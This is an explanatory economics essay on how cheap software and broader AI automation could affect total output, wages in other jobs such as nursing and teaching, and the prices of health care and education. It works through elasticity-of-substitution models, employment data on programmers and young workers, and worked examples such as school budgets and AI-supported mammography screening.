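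A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that computers earn for their owners has fallen from about 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent. This suggests that other tasks are not easy to replace with computing, because if they were, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

### Unlimited software

Let S be the output of software tasks, X the output of all other tasks and σ the elasticity of substitution between them. To keep the formulas short, let p = (1−σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below one. Total output Y then satisfies

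1/Y^p = a/X^p + b/S^p

where a and b are fixed weights. In competitive markets, software's share of spending, s, equals the fraction of the right-hand side that comes from the software term. Everything else makes up the remaining 1−s.

Now suppose software becomes unlimited while X stays the same. The software term falls to zero, so 1/Y^p falls to 1−s times its old value. Output therefore rises by a factor of

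(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, this factor is 1/(1−s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so the factor is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. A delivery route works the same way. If a trip takes 100 minutes and 2 of them are spent waiting at a toll booth, removing the booth lets the driver make about 2 percent more trips, which is the most that any improvement to the booth can achieve.

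| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times as much software | A hundred times as much | Unlimited software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.75 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 4.7% | 9.6% | no limit |

In the Cobb–Douglas case, output is proportional to S^0.02, where S is the quantity of software. Each tenfold increase in software therefore raises output by about 4.7 percent, and the total gain has no upper limit. At an elasticity of substitution of one half, the first tenfold increase produces most of the possible gain.

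The elasticity hardly matters for small improvements. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the rule that when automation becomes 1 percent more productive, GDP rises by 1 percent times the AI sector's size relative to GDP. If the sector's size is 2 percent of GDP, GDP rises by 0.02 percent. As improvements add up, the elasticity determines how soon the gains run out.

The 2 percent gain leaves out the benefit of moving labor and equipment from software to other tasks, because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of those tasks fixed. If software no longer needed these resources and they were just as productive elsewhere, the output of other tasks would also grow by about 2 percent. The total gain would then be 4.1 percent at an elasticity of one half and 2.9 percent at 0.3.

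Software's share may also be larger than 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti base that figure on the publishing industries, which include software companies and made up less than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2021. Those industries don't include programmers who work for banks and hospitals. Doubling the share to 4 percent would roughly double every gain the table lists for unlimited software.

### When AI does more than write software

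Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all work that a person could do remotely at a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. If AI could do an unlimited amount of it, GDP would rise by a little under 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.3.

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a similar result from a different starting point. In its scenario, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent, which implies an elasticity of only about 0.2.

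The elasticity matters far more here than it did for software. With a third of GDP automated, the gain is 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. The gain also depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. If they could all do the remaining human tasks equally well, it would be about 48 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. But so many new applicants would push down pay in those jobs.

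Even automating 95 percent of the economy, measured by cost, would make output only about 3.6 times as large at an elasticity of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might be left include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

These calculations compare two moments and ignore the time in between. To follow the economy over time, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which produces better machines and leads to more automation. They then ran the model from 2020 under different assumptions about which tasks machines can eventually do. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, the long-run outcomes are very different:

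| Tasks that only people can do | Labor share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | falls to zero | explodes |
| A share that shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | about 64% | rises slowly toward 19% a year |
| 3% of tasks, permanently | rises to 100% | falls to about 0.5% a year |

The last row is Baumol's growth slowdown, with people improving at the remaining tasks by only half a percent a year. Yet for about the first 75 years, the three paths look almost the same. Growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. That figure was 19 percent in the January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, so the estimate is not very precise.

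In a faster scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this scenario puts growth in 2020 at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than a forecast.

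### Whether the estimate is too low

Software's recent contribution to growth seems to exceed a 2 percent ceiling. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates that software products and software research contributed half of the growth in American labor productivity from 2017 to 2024. Productivity grew by 2 percent a year, so software added about 1 percentage point a year, or about 7 percent over the period.

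Generative AI probably contributed little to this gain, since Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of AI tools. The two estimates also measure different things, because Bontadini and colleagues count research as well as products. Still, since the technology added 7 percent in seven years, it may well add more than another 2 percent.

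Cheap software can also automate other work. A hospital that uses it to automate billing saves on clerks as well as on programs. Adding billing to the automated share accounts for this in the formula. If software and the tasks it took over made up 10 percent of GDP, unlimited output of all of them would raise GDP by 4.6 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 11 percent at 0.5. These gains are much larger than those from software alone, but they require AI to do the other tasks well.

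New products are harder to include. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks and treat an invention as a better way to do one of them, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. Their model therefore leaves out programs that let people do something they never did before. They considered a version with new products but left it for later because it was much more complicated.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, one stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, but companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was holding them back. AI might also make scientists more productive than the historical data imply, and behave less like a machine and more like a growing supply of digital workers.

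These are good reasons to expect faster growth than in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario. But their model already includes a feedback loop from automation to research, and growth still accelerates slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several weak links in research that could slow AI's self-improvement, including tasks that AI agents cannot do, a shortage of computing power for experiments and a lack of good data. How much each one matters again depends on how easily researchers can substitute something else for what is missing. Coey also concedes that suggesting such additions is much easier than modeling them.

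In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) argues that slow growth can accompany large gains in welfare. In his example, people consume houses and code in a fixed ratio, like haircuts and lamps in Baumol's case, and half the workers start out making each. Growth falls to zero as programmers move into building, but people end up with twice as much of both goods.

Coey is right that a final growth rate near zero is a poor measure of how well people live. But welfare doubles only because half of all workers used to write code. If only 2 percent had written code, people would end up with about 2 percent more of everything, which is no more than Jones and Tonetti's formula allows.

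Coey also notes that GDP can miss the value of new technology, as it largely missed the benefits of better lighting. People may benefit greatly from free software in ways that never appear in the statistics. Those benefits would make them better off, but would not give a barbershop's customers more money to spend on haircuts or bring the barber a better job offer.

His point about substitutes matters more for pay. The elasticity of substitution can change, and cheap AI would encourage companies to design products that replace slow, labor-intensive services. If they succeeded, the economy could move from the first rows of the software table toward the last.

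The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Its author expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical ones. Energy or other limits, rather than human labor, would then hold back growth, and the elasticities in Jones and Tonetti's model would no longer matter. The disagreement is mainly about when general-purpose robots will arrive, and they need more than cheap software.

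In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) respond to similar forecasts from people in the AI industry. Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent, about twice the historical rate, a much more reasonable baseline. In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave self-driving cars as an example of the delay. They had completed a desert race organized by the American military's research agency more than 20 years earlier. He also expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

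### How much pay could rise

Cheap software alone could probably raise average pay once, by 1 to 4 percent, if labor's share of income stayed the same. Spread over ten years, that is 0.1 to 0.4 percent a year. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would raise pay by 22 percent over the same decade.

AI that spreads to many tasks could make an economy much richer than cheap software alone could. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of how much AI would add to annual productivity growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Moll and Imas's baseline implies 2 or 3 extra points a year.

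| Source of the gain | Extra rise in average pay if the labor share does not change |
|---|---|
| Unlimited software alone | 1–4%, once |
| AI, Acemoglu's estimate | less than 1% after ten years |
| AI, Aghion and Bunel's estimate | about 7% after ten years |
| AI, Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario | 13% by 2060 |
| AI, Moll and Imas's baseline | 21–34% after ten years |

The last row is plausible only if AI transforms a large part of the economy soon. Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024 and looks low after two more years of rapid progress. A gain of 5 to 20 percent over a decade seems a reasonable estimate for AI in general, and several times more than software alone could produce.

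A falling labor share could easily cancel workers' gain from cheap software. In Jones and Tonetti's data for private business, the labor share fell from 67 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. A further drop of just over 1 point would cancel workers' gain from a 2 percent rise in income, and would take about three years at that pace. To cancel a 20 percent gain, the labor share would have to fall to about 48 percent.

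## Whether cheap software raises or lowers pay in other jobs

Cheap software could affect pay in other jobs in three ways. Software companies might hire so many people that schools and hospitals have to pay more to keep their staff. Software companies might instead need fewer workers, and those they no longer need would compete for jobs elsewhere. Or the savings might go mostly to the owners of AI and computing equipment, so that pay in other jobs would depend on what the owners buy and build. More than one of these can happen at once, since a data center that needs electricians may also run the AI that replaces a junior programmer.

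### When software companies hire more people

A technician who can earn $150 an hour installing cooling systems in data centers will not accept less for repairing a family's air conditioner. Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, uses this example to argue that AI will raise pay even in jobs unrelated to it, such as dog walking. Danco works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

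Danco connects the cost disease to the Jevons paradox, the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that people used more coal as it became cheaper. Other employers have to raise pay only if the fast-improving industry creates attractive new jobs, which happens only if customers buy much more of what has become cheaper. Danco's clearest example is transistors, whose price has fallen about a billionfold since 1965, and people now use trillions of times as many. A trillionfold increase would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.3 (leaving out the minus sign), although some of the growth came from higher incomes and new inventions.

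In a simple case, companies hire more programmers if the elasticity of demand for software is above one and cut jobs if it is below one. Suppose 100 programmers make all the software and their pay is its only cost. AI doubles what each of them produces, and competition halves the price. As with the lamp makers, companies then need more workers only if customers buy more than twice as much. At half the price, that means customers spend more on software in total, which happens only when the elasticity is above one.

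More generally, if output per programmer rises by a factor A and the elasticity is ε, the number of programmers that companies want at the old rate of pay changes by a factor of

A^(ε−1)

| Price elasticity of demand | Software sold at half the price | Programmers wanted at the old pay | Pay if there are always 100 programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | 71 | down 50% |
| 1 | up 100% | 100 | unchanged |
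| 1.5 | up 183% | 141 | up 26% |
| 2 | up 300% | 200 | up 41% |

The last column assumes that nobody can enter or leave programming. In practice some people can, so pay changes less and the effect spreads to other jobs.

The dividing line for the elasticity of demand can be much higher than one if the price falls by a smaller percentage than the labor needed. If a working system costs $100, of which $30 pays for writing code, doubling the speed of coding lowers the cost only to $85. To keep everyone who only writes code employed, customers would have to buy twice as many systems, which requires an elasticity above 4. If the same people also review and maintain the software, the labor needed for each system falls by 15 percent, the same as the price, and the dividing line is back at one.

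Software prices also have to fall, and they rose in early 2026. However, a bank that writes its own programs saves money as soon as its programmers work faster, whatever software companies charge. This matters because more than half of American programmers work in industries where they make up less than a tenth of the staff (Crane and Soto, 2026, *AI and Coder Employment*).

Even a strong hiring boom would draw few people from other jobs. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, find that about 3.7 percent of American workers are in occupations that rely heavily on programming. Hiring 41 percent more of them would take another 1.5 percent of the workforce. Canada's oil industry was about that size and still raised pay far away, but few barbers could credibly threaten to leave for programming jobs. Kemeny and Osman estimate that doubling technology jobs in an American city raises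 real pay in local services by 1 to 6 percent, which is probably a better guide to the effect on other jobs.

### Programmers since 2022

The number of software developers in the United States has grown by more than 400,000 since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) attributes this to elastic demand. Output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Real software output grew faster, by about 9.3 percent a year, so companies needed more developers even though each one produced more.

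Crane and Soto looked at a broader group that also includes web developers, database administrators and people whose job title is "computer programmer." Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. Some of the slowdown happened because the industries that employ programmers were growing more slowly. After allowing for this, Crane and Soto estimate that growth was about 3 percentage points a year lower than before.

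| Where programmers work | Growth in their number before ChatGPT, percent a year | Growth since |
|---|---|---|
| Industries where more than 10% of staff are programmers | 6.1 | about 0 |
| All other industries | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Whole economy | 4.9 | 1.0 |

These figures are consistent with Bessen's if employers have been hiring developers while cutting other programming jobs. Bessen notes that the number of people with the title "computer programmer" has been falling for decades. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter on the effects of AI, adds that Crane and Soto's method leaves out self-employed people, so some of the missing programmers may have started their own businesses.

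Output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while the number of jobs kept growing, so Bessen doubts that a 50 percent gain in productivity would cost jobs. But the earlier increase took 22 years. If software output keeps growing by 9.3 percent a year, the number of developers would grow by about 3 percent a year with productivity growth of 6 percent, and would fall with productivity growth above 9.3 percent. Programmers reported gains to METR that were several times faster than that. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and to develop new products. Programmers could therefore lose jobs for several years even if demand is elastic in the long run.

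Demand can also become less elastic over time. During the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labor needed to make a given amount of cloth, but textile employment still grew for decades because people bought so much more of it. By the mid-20th century closets were full, as Bessen puts it, and cheaper cloth no longer attracted many new buyers. He thinks the same could happen to software but sees little sign of it yet.

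On this evidence, programming was still adding jobs in early 2026, but too slowly to force many other employers to raise pay.

### When office workers look for other jobs

Danco's argument works in reverse if the new jobs do not appear. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, predicts that many displaced workers would move into the jobs AI cannot do and make those services cheaper. Tracy Alloway raised the same possibility in April 2026 in *Planet Money Turned Everyday Annoyances Into an Economics Book*, an episode of Odd Lots, the Bloomberg podcast she co-hosts. According to Siegler's *Alloway's Antidote To Baumol's Cost Disease*, she said that if AI raises productivity in many industries without raising pay there, the cost disease will stop and might reverse.

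In a reversal of the cost disease, pay falls in the jobs that compete with labor-intensive services for workers, so the relative price of those services falls. Alloway and Danco agree about how pay in some jobs affects pay in others, but they disagree about whether AI will create enough good jobs to make schools, hospitals and repair companies compete for workers.

How far pay would fall depends mainly on how many people are looking for other work. As a rough guide, suppose customers spend a fixed total on labor in other jobs, so each additional worker leaves less pay for the others.

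| Who has to find other work | Increase in workers in other jobs | Change in their pay |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of programmers | 1.0% | down 1.0% |
| All programmers | 3.8% | down 3.7% |
| A fifth of all office workers, if half of all workers have office jobs | 20% | down 17% |

The assumption exaggerates the fall, because newcomers also produce something and spend what they earn. The table shows that even if all programmers had to find other work, pay in other jobs would fall by about as much as the 1 to 4 percent that cheap software might add. For pay to fall much overall, AI would have to displace accountants, clerks, lawyers and many others as well.

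The economist Ioana Marinescu and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording have built a model in which AI raises pay at first and lowers it later. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* divides the economy into an "intelligence" sector, where people work with information, and a physical sector. As AI takes over intelligence work, people move into physical jobs. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording explains that AI pushes up pay in those jobs by producing more designs, plans and diagnoses, which make physical workers more valuable, while the arrival of more workers pushes pay down by making physical labor less scarce.

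Invented numbers can illustrate the two forces. Suppose physical workers together receive a fixed share of national income. AI first raises income by 10 percent and the number of physical workers by 4 percent, so each of them earns about 6 percent more. Later, income is 20 percent above its starting level and the number of physical workers is 30 percent above its own, so each earns about 8 percent less than at the start.

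Pay can fall in this model only if the share of people doing intelligence work shrinks, and even then a large enough rise in output can keep pay from falling. At high levels of automation, pay falls more steeply if buyers can easily replace physical output with intelligence output. Kording stresses that this rise and fall in pay depends on the model's settings and is not a prediction.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, reaches a different result for nurses and teachers. In its model, pay falls for people whose work AI can do, because they compete with an ever cheaper product, while the pay of doctors, teachers and nurses rises in exact proportion to GDP. Jackson and Kanik assume that coders cannot become teachers, so displaced coders do not compete for teaching jobs. In Marinescu and Kording's model, people can change sectors, and physical workers'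 pay can then fall. The two results differ mainly over how many office workers could do the other jobs and how soon, which is an empirical question.

### Who could become a nurse or a teacher

People can enter some care jobs almost immediately. In the United States, federal rules require only 75 hours of training for a home health aide. Many states let university graduates teach while they work toward their teaching qualification. Someone with a degree in another subject can usually become a registered nurse after one or two years of study, though nursing schools would need places for them. Becoming a doctor takes four years of medical school and at least three more of hospital training.

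Displaced office workers would therefore move into child care and home care within months, schools within a year or two, and doctors' offices only after most of a decade. Pay would probably fall first where it is already low. The economist Servaas Storm describes the stagnant sector as an employer of last resort, hiring people who cannot find work elsewhere and paying them little. That description fits day care centers better than hospitals, where licensing requirements keep out most applicants.

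Many displaced workers would not want these jobs. A 50-year-old accountant may prefer early retirement or a lower-paid office job to lifting patients. But a student who sees few openings for programmers can choose nursing from the start, so the supply of nurses could grow a few years after entry-level office jobs decline, even if no programmer retrains.

Health care could also absorb many new workers without lowering pay. Employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023, according to Haver Analytics, mainly because populations are aging and patients are still waiting for treatment after the pandemic. The sector now provides roughly 14 or 15 percent of all jobs. It would have to grow by about 7 percent to employ a quarter of all programmers. If AI displaced a tenth of the whole workforce,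 the sector would have to grow by about 70 percent to employ them all.

AI could also change what these jobs require. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two office jobs that consisted largely of routine tasks, many of which computers later took over.

| Occupation | Change in pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | up 39% | down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | down 13% | up 175% |

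Computers automated the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, so the remaining work demanded more expertise. Fewer people could do it, and they earned more. Inventory clerks earned less because computers automated their harder tasks, leaving work that required less expertise and that many more people could do.

The same could happen in schools and hospitals. If AI takes over nurses' paperwork, the remaining work is more skilled, and a hospital may have to pay more per hour for it. If AI plans lessons and answers pupils' questions, a school might hire adults with fewer qualifications to supervise the classroom. Teachers' pay could then fall even if no programmers moved into teaching.

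### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

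Employers created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests this is because dismissing staff costs money and loses the experience a company needs to use AI well, while normal turnover shrinks the workforce within a few years anyway. Experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI did about as well as those in other jobs. Davis proposes in the Dallas Fed article *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that AI can replace textbook knowledge but complements knowledge gained from experience, which beginners have little of.

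AI may not be the only cause of the gap in young people's employment between exposed and other jobs. Some of the gap dates from before ChatGPT. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 9 percentage points rather than about 18. But the gap remained when they left out technology companies and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Young people's employment fell most in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid.

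The payroll data also allow a rough test of the reversal. If young people who could not get office jobs were crowding into less exposed work, their numbers there should have grown faster than those of older workers. In the three less exposed groups, employment grew by 5 to 16 percent at every age, and the youngest did not stand out. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2 percent. There is no sign yet that young people are crowding into less exposed work. Those missing from the payroll data may be studying, out of work, or employed by companies outside the sample.

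Studies of pay have reached different results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had changed the number of workers but not their base pay. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found nearly the opposite in finance, information, professional services and other office industries. They compared occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th.

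| Outcome in highly exposed occupations, relative to barely exposed ones | Change since ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | down 4.9% |
| Pay offered in job postings, 2026 | down 8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions, 2026 | down 10.8% |
| Employment | no detectable change |
| Share of workers who move to another job each year | down 2.8 percentage points |

Starting pay should change first, because companies can offer a new employee less without cutting anyone's salary. That may explain why the payroll records show no change in base pay, but it does not explain why median pay for all workers fell in government survey data. A data company estimated some of the starting salaries from job titles, locations and other details. Pay fell most in junior positions, including those held by people over 40.

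Job moves have fallen by more than a quarter, which weakens the kind of threat to leave that won workers raises during the Canadian oil boom. Azar and colleagues found that people in jobs exposed to AI had become less likely to leave, and less likely to quit over low pay, so their employers have more power to set wages. A hospital whose data analyst no longer gets offers from software companies has less reason to give that analyst a raise.

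Both studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, so neither can show whether AI has raised or lowered nurses' or barbers' pay. If nurses' pay rose by 3 percent and programmers' pay did not change, the studies would find only that programmers had fallen 3 percent behind. The Economist's *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong* reports that employment rose by 4 percent and real pay by 3 percent across more than 100 large American office occupations after late 2022. That is slow growth, but one would not expect it if AI had already displaced office workers on a large scale.

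Carollo and colleagues, in their review for the Federal Reserve, call AI's effects on the labor market so far "small and somewhat mixed." They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* is more skeptical and considers it premature to say that AI has harmed particular groups. The evidence on young workers is stronger than that suggests. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that the gap has continued to widen and that researchers have found similar effects on hiring in Britain.

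Forecasts of a shift toward manual work are also fairly modest. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Is Waging War on White-Collar Jobs. It Won’t End Well* (2025) describes a study of two centuries of innovation. The study projects that over the next decade, demand relative to mid-wage occupations will fall by 0.85 percent a year for clerical workers, 0.59 percent for managers and 0.29 percent for professionals. Over ten years, the declines would total about 8, 6 and 3 percent. Manual workers could make up a larger share of jobs without growing in number, as Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* explains.

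### When the owners keep the gain

Suppose a software company replaces programmers with AI and cuts its payroll by $10 million. If it neither hires more people nor lowers its prices, its owners keep the savings, and pay in other jobs depends on how they use the money.

| What the owners do with $10 million | Part that goes to pay | Other workers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spend it on restaurants, tutors and home help | 80% | $8 million |
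| Build a data center, using mostly imported equipment | 30% | $3 million |
| Buy existing shares or land | almost none | almost nothing at first |

The percentages are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic. Restaurant spending creates demand for cooks and waiters. Building a data center requires electricians, plumbers, welders and cooling technicians, but much of the cost is computer chips. When someone buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller, who may not spend it on anything that requires work.

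Data center builders compete with households for skilled tradespeople. If a cooling technician charges $75 an hour, a two-hour repair costs a household $150 in labor. If data centers bid the rate up to Danco's figure of $150 an hour, the same repair costs $300, although the technician works no faster. Danco expects the effect to spread as apprentices who would have become plumbers train for air conditioning work instead. Households are likely to face the same competition for electricians, because data centers consist largely of electrical equipment.

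The $150 is an illustration, not a measured wage, so it does not establish how much electricians or technicians have gained. The effect should be largest near the building sites and among people willing to travel to them, as in the Canadian oil boom. It should also weaken when construction slows, because running a data center takes far fewer people than building one. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centers has climbed sharply, and they expect more as companies carry out announced plans. For now, workers in these trades are the most likely to see their pay rise because of AI. They fit Baumol's theory well, but their pay is rising because companies are building AI, not because software is getting cheaper.

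The people who build AI should gain even more. In Jackson and Kanik's model, these workers' pay grows faster than GDP because every other industry has to compete with AI companies for them. If a single company controls AI, it charges more, sells less and hires fewer of them. It also displaces fewer of the workers who compete with AI, so those workers' pay falls less.

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys its AI from abroad. In the model, cheap AI may first lower the real wages of the workers it displaces, and a supplier with market power may then raise the price of AI and lower their real wages again. The profits also go abroad, so domestic electricians and tutors do not benefit from the owners' spending.

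Some evidence suggests that owners have been gaining at workers' expense. Fortune (2026) reports that American profit margins are near their highest since the Second World War because companies used AI as an excuse to raise prices while holding pay flat, not because AI made them more productive. The labor share has fallen too, but Quartz (2026) notes that it has been falling for decades, so generative AI cannot be the main cause. Fortune also mentions rising electricity bills near data centers, which reduce the real pay of households that gain nothing from the construction.

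### Rising pay with a falling labor share

Workers can earn more even if their share of income falls, as long as income grows enough. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation usually has this result. Automation lowers the labor share but raises output per hour, so for a given amount of machinery per worker, there is one labor share at which pay is highest. If the labor share is above that level, more automation raises pay.

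They estimate that it is above that point in all twelve rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share, say from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise average pay by 2.4 percent, which requires output per hour to rise by about 3.4 percent. A nurse whose pay rose with the average would go from $40 to about $41 an hour. Autor and Kausik attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the falling labor share.

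The result applies only if companies compete and the labor share falls because of better methods. If the share falls because companies use their market power to raise prices, as Fortune describes, workers get a smaller share without the extra output, and their pay falls. Autor and Kausik acknowledge this and add that pay could fall in some sectors even when average pay rises.

Another weakness of the estimate is that its formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit of measurement. Capital per hour is a few hundred when measured in dollars, which makes the logarithm large, but less than one when measured in thousands of dollars, which makes it negative. The size of the effect, and perhaps even its direction, may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. The general argument does not have this problem, but it shows only that pay can rise when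 the labor share falls, not that it will.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the effect on pay as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation takes tasks away from people, while more machinery and buildings make people more productive at the tasks they still do. Pay can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but it collapses if machines can eventually do everything people can. Marinescu and Kording find that pay starts to rise again once AI has taken over all intelligence work, because physical workers still benefit from more capital. They also find that adding more AI soon makes little difference.

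In all of these models, pay rises when automation produces a lot of extra output and workers can move to other productive jobs. It falls when the extra output is small or when too many people compete for the remaining jobs. Cheap software alone adds only a few percent to output and displaces few people, so it should raise or lower average pay only slightly. AI that can do most office work would have much larger effects that both raise and lower pay, and the evidence up to late 2026 does not settle which would be stronger.

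### Who gains when pay makes a service cheaper

Suppose displaced office workers become barbers and drive barbers' pay down from $20 to $16 an hour. If labor is the only cost, the price of a half-hour haircut falls from $10 to $8. Whether the haircut is more affordable depends on how the customer's own pay has changed.

| Customer | Hourly pay before and after | Work needed to buy a haircut |
|---|---|---|
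| An electrician whose pay has not changed | $20, then $20 | 30 minutes, then 24 |
| A barber | $20, then $16 | 30 minutes both times |
| A programmer who has become a barber | $60, then $16 | 10 minutes, then 30 |

The electrician gains, and so do retired people and shareholders whose income does not come from a job. The barber gains nothing from the lower price and can buy fewer lamps or groceries than before. The former programmer has to work three times as long for a haircut that costs 20 percent less. Siegler makes the same point about lawyers, whose lower fees would help clients but hurt the lawyers.

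People whose pay falls can find a service harder to afford even when its price falls too. If pay makes up 80 percent of a day care center's costs and everyone's pay there falls by 20 percent, its prices fall by only 16 percent. A parent whose pay has also fallen by 20 percent then has to work 5 percent longer to pay for the same care.

If barbers instead learned to give an equally good haircut in 24 minutes and still earned $20 an hour, a haircut would also cost $8, but the electrician and the barber would each have to work only 24 minutes to pay for one.

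## What AI could do to the prices of health care and education

Schools and hospitals pay for buildings, equipment and supplies as well as staff, so the price of one unit of their service, such as a year of schooling or a hospital stay, is

price = (pay per hour × staff hours per unit + other costs per unit) × markup

AI can affect the prices of health care and education through staff pay, staff hours, other costs and the markup. Pay depends on how hard other employers compete for teachers and nurses. Hours fall if AI helps staff do the same work in less time. Other costs include software. The markup rises if a hospital finds a way to charge more for the same care.

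### A 10 percent raise at a school

Suppose a school spends $10,000 a year on each pupil, $8,000 of it on pay. A 10 percent raise adds $800, or 8 percent of the total. To get back to $10,000, the school has to cut staff hours per pupil by about 9 percent (1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91). It could increase class sizes from 25 to 27 or 28, or keep them the same and employ far fewer assistants and office staff.

This division of the budget is realistic. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, salaries and benefits make up roughly four-fifths of American public schools' running costs. The rest goes to heating, buses, food, books and software. Suppose software takes 2 percent of the budget, the same as its share of the whole economy.

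| Change at the school | Effect on yearly cost per pupil |
|---|---|
| Pay rises 10% | up $800 |
| Software licences fall to half price | down $100 |
| Software becomes free | down $200 |
| Staff hours per pupil fall 9% after the raise | down $800 |

Free software would offset a quarter of one raise, and the school could make that saving only once. Pay is a smaller part of a hospital's costs, about 56 percent in the United States, so a 10 percent raise adds 5.6 percent to the total. The hospital would still need the same 9 percent cut in staff hours per patient to offset it. AI's effect on both services therefore depends much more on staff time than on the price of software.

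### One reading instead of two

In standard Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this method or one supported by AI. In the AI-supported method, software estimated the risk in each image, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

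Breast cancer screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that with AI, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do and screening found 29 percent more cancers. Radiologists therefore did 57 percent less reading per cancer found.

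This is strong evidence that AI can save skilled staff time without making care worse, but neither source reports what happened to costs. If a screening costs $100 and $20 of that pays for radiologists to read the images, 44 percent less reading would save $8.80, minus the fee for the software. The clinic still needs the machine and someone to take the images. American clinics would probably save less, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

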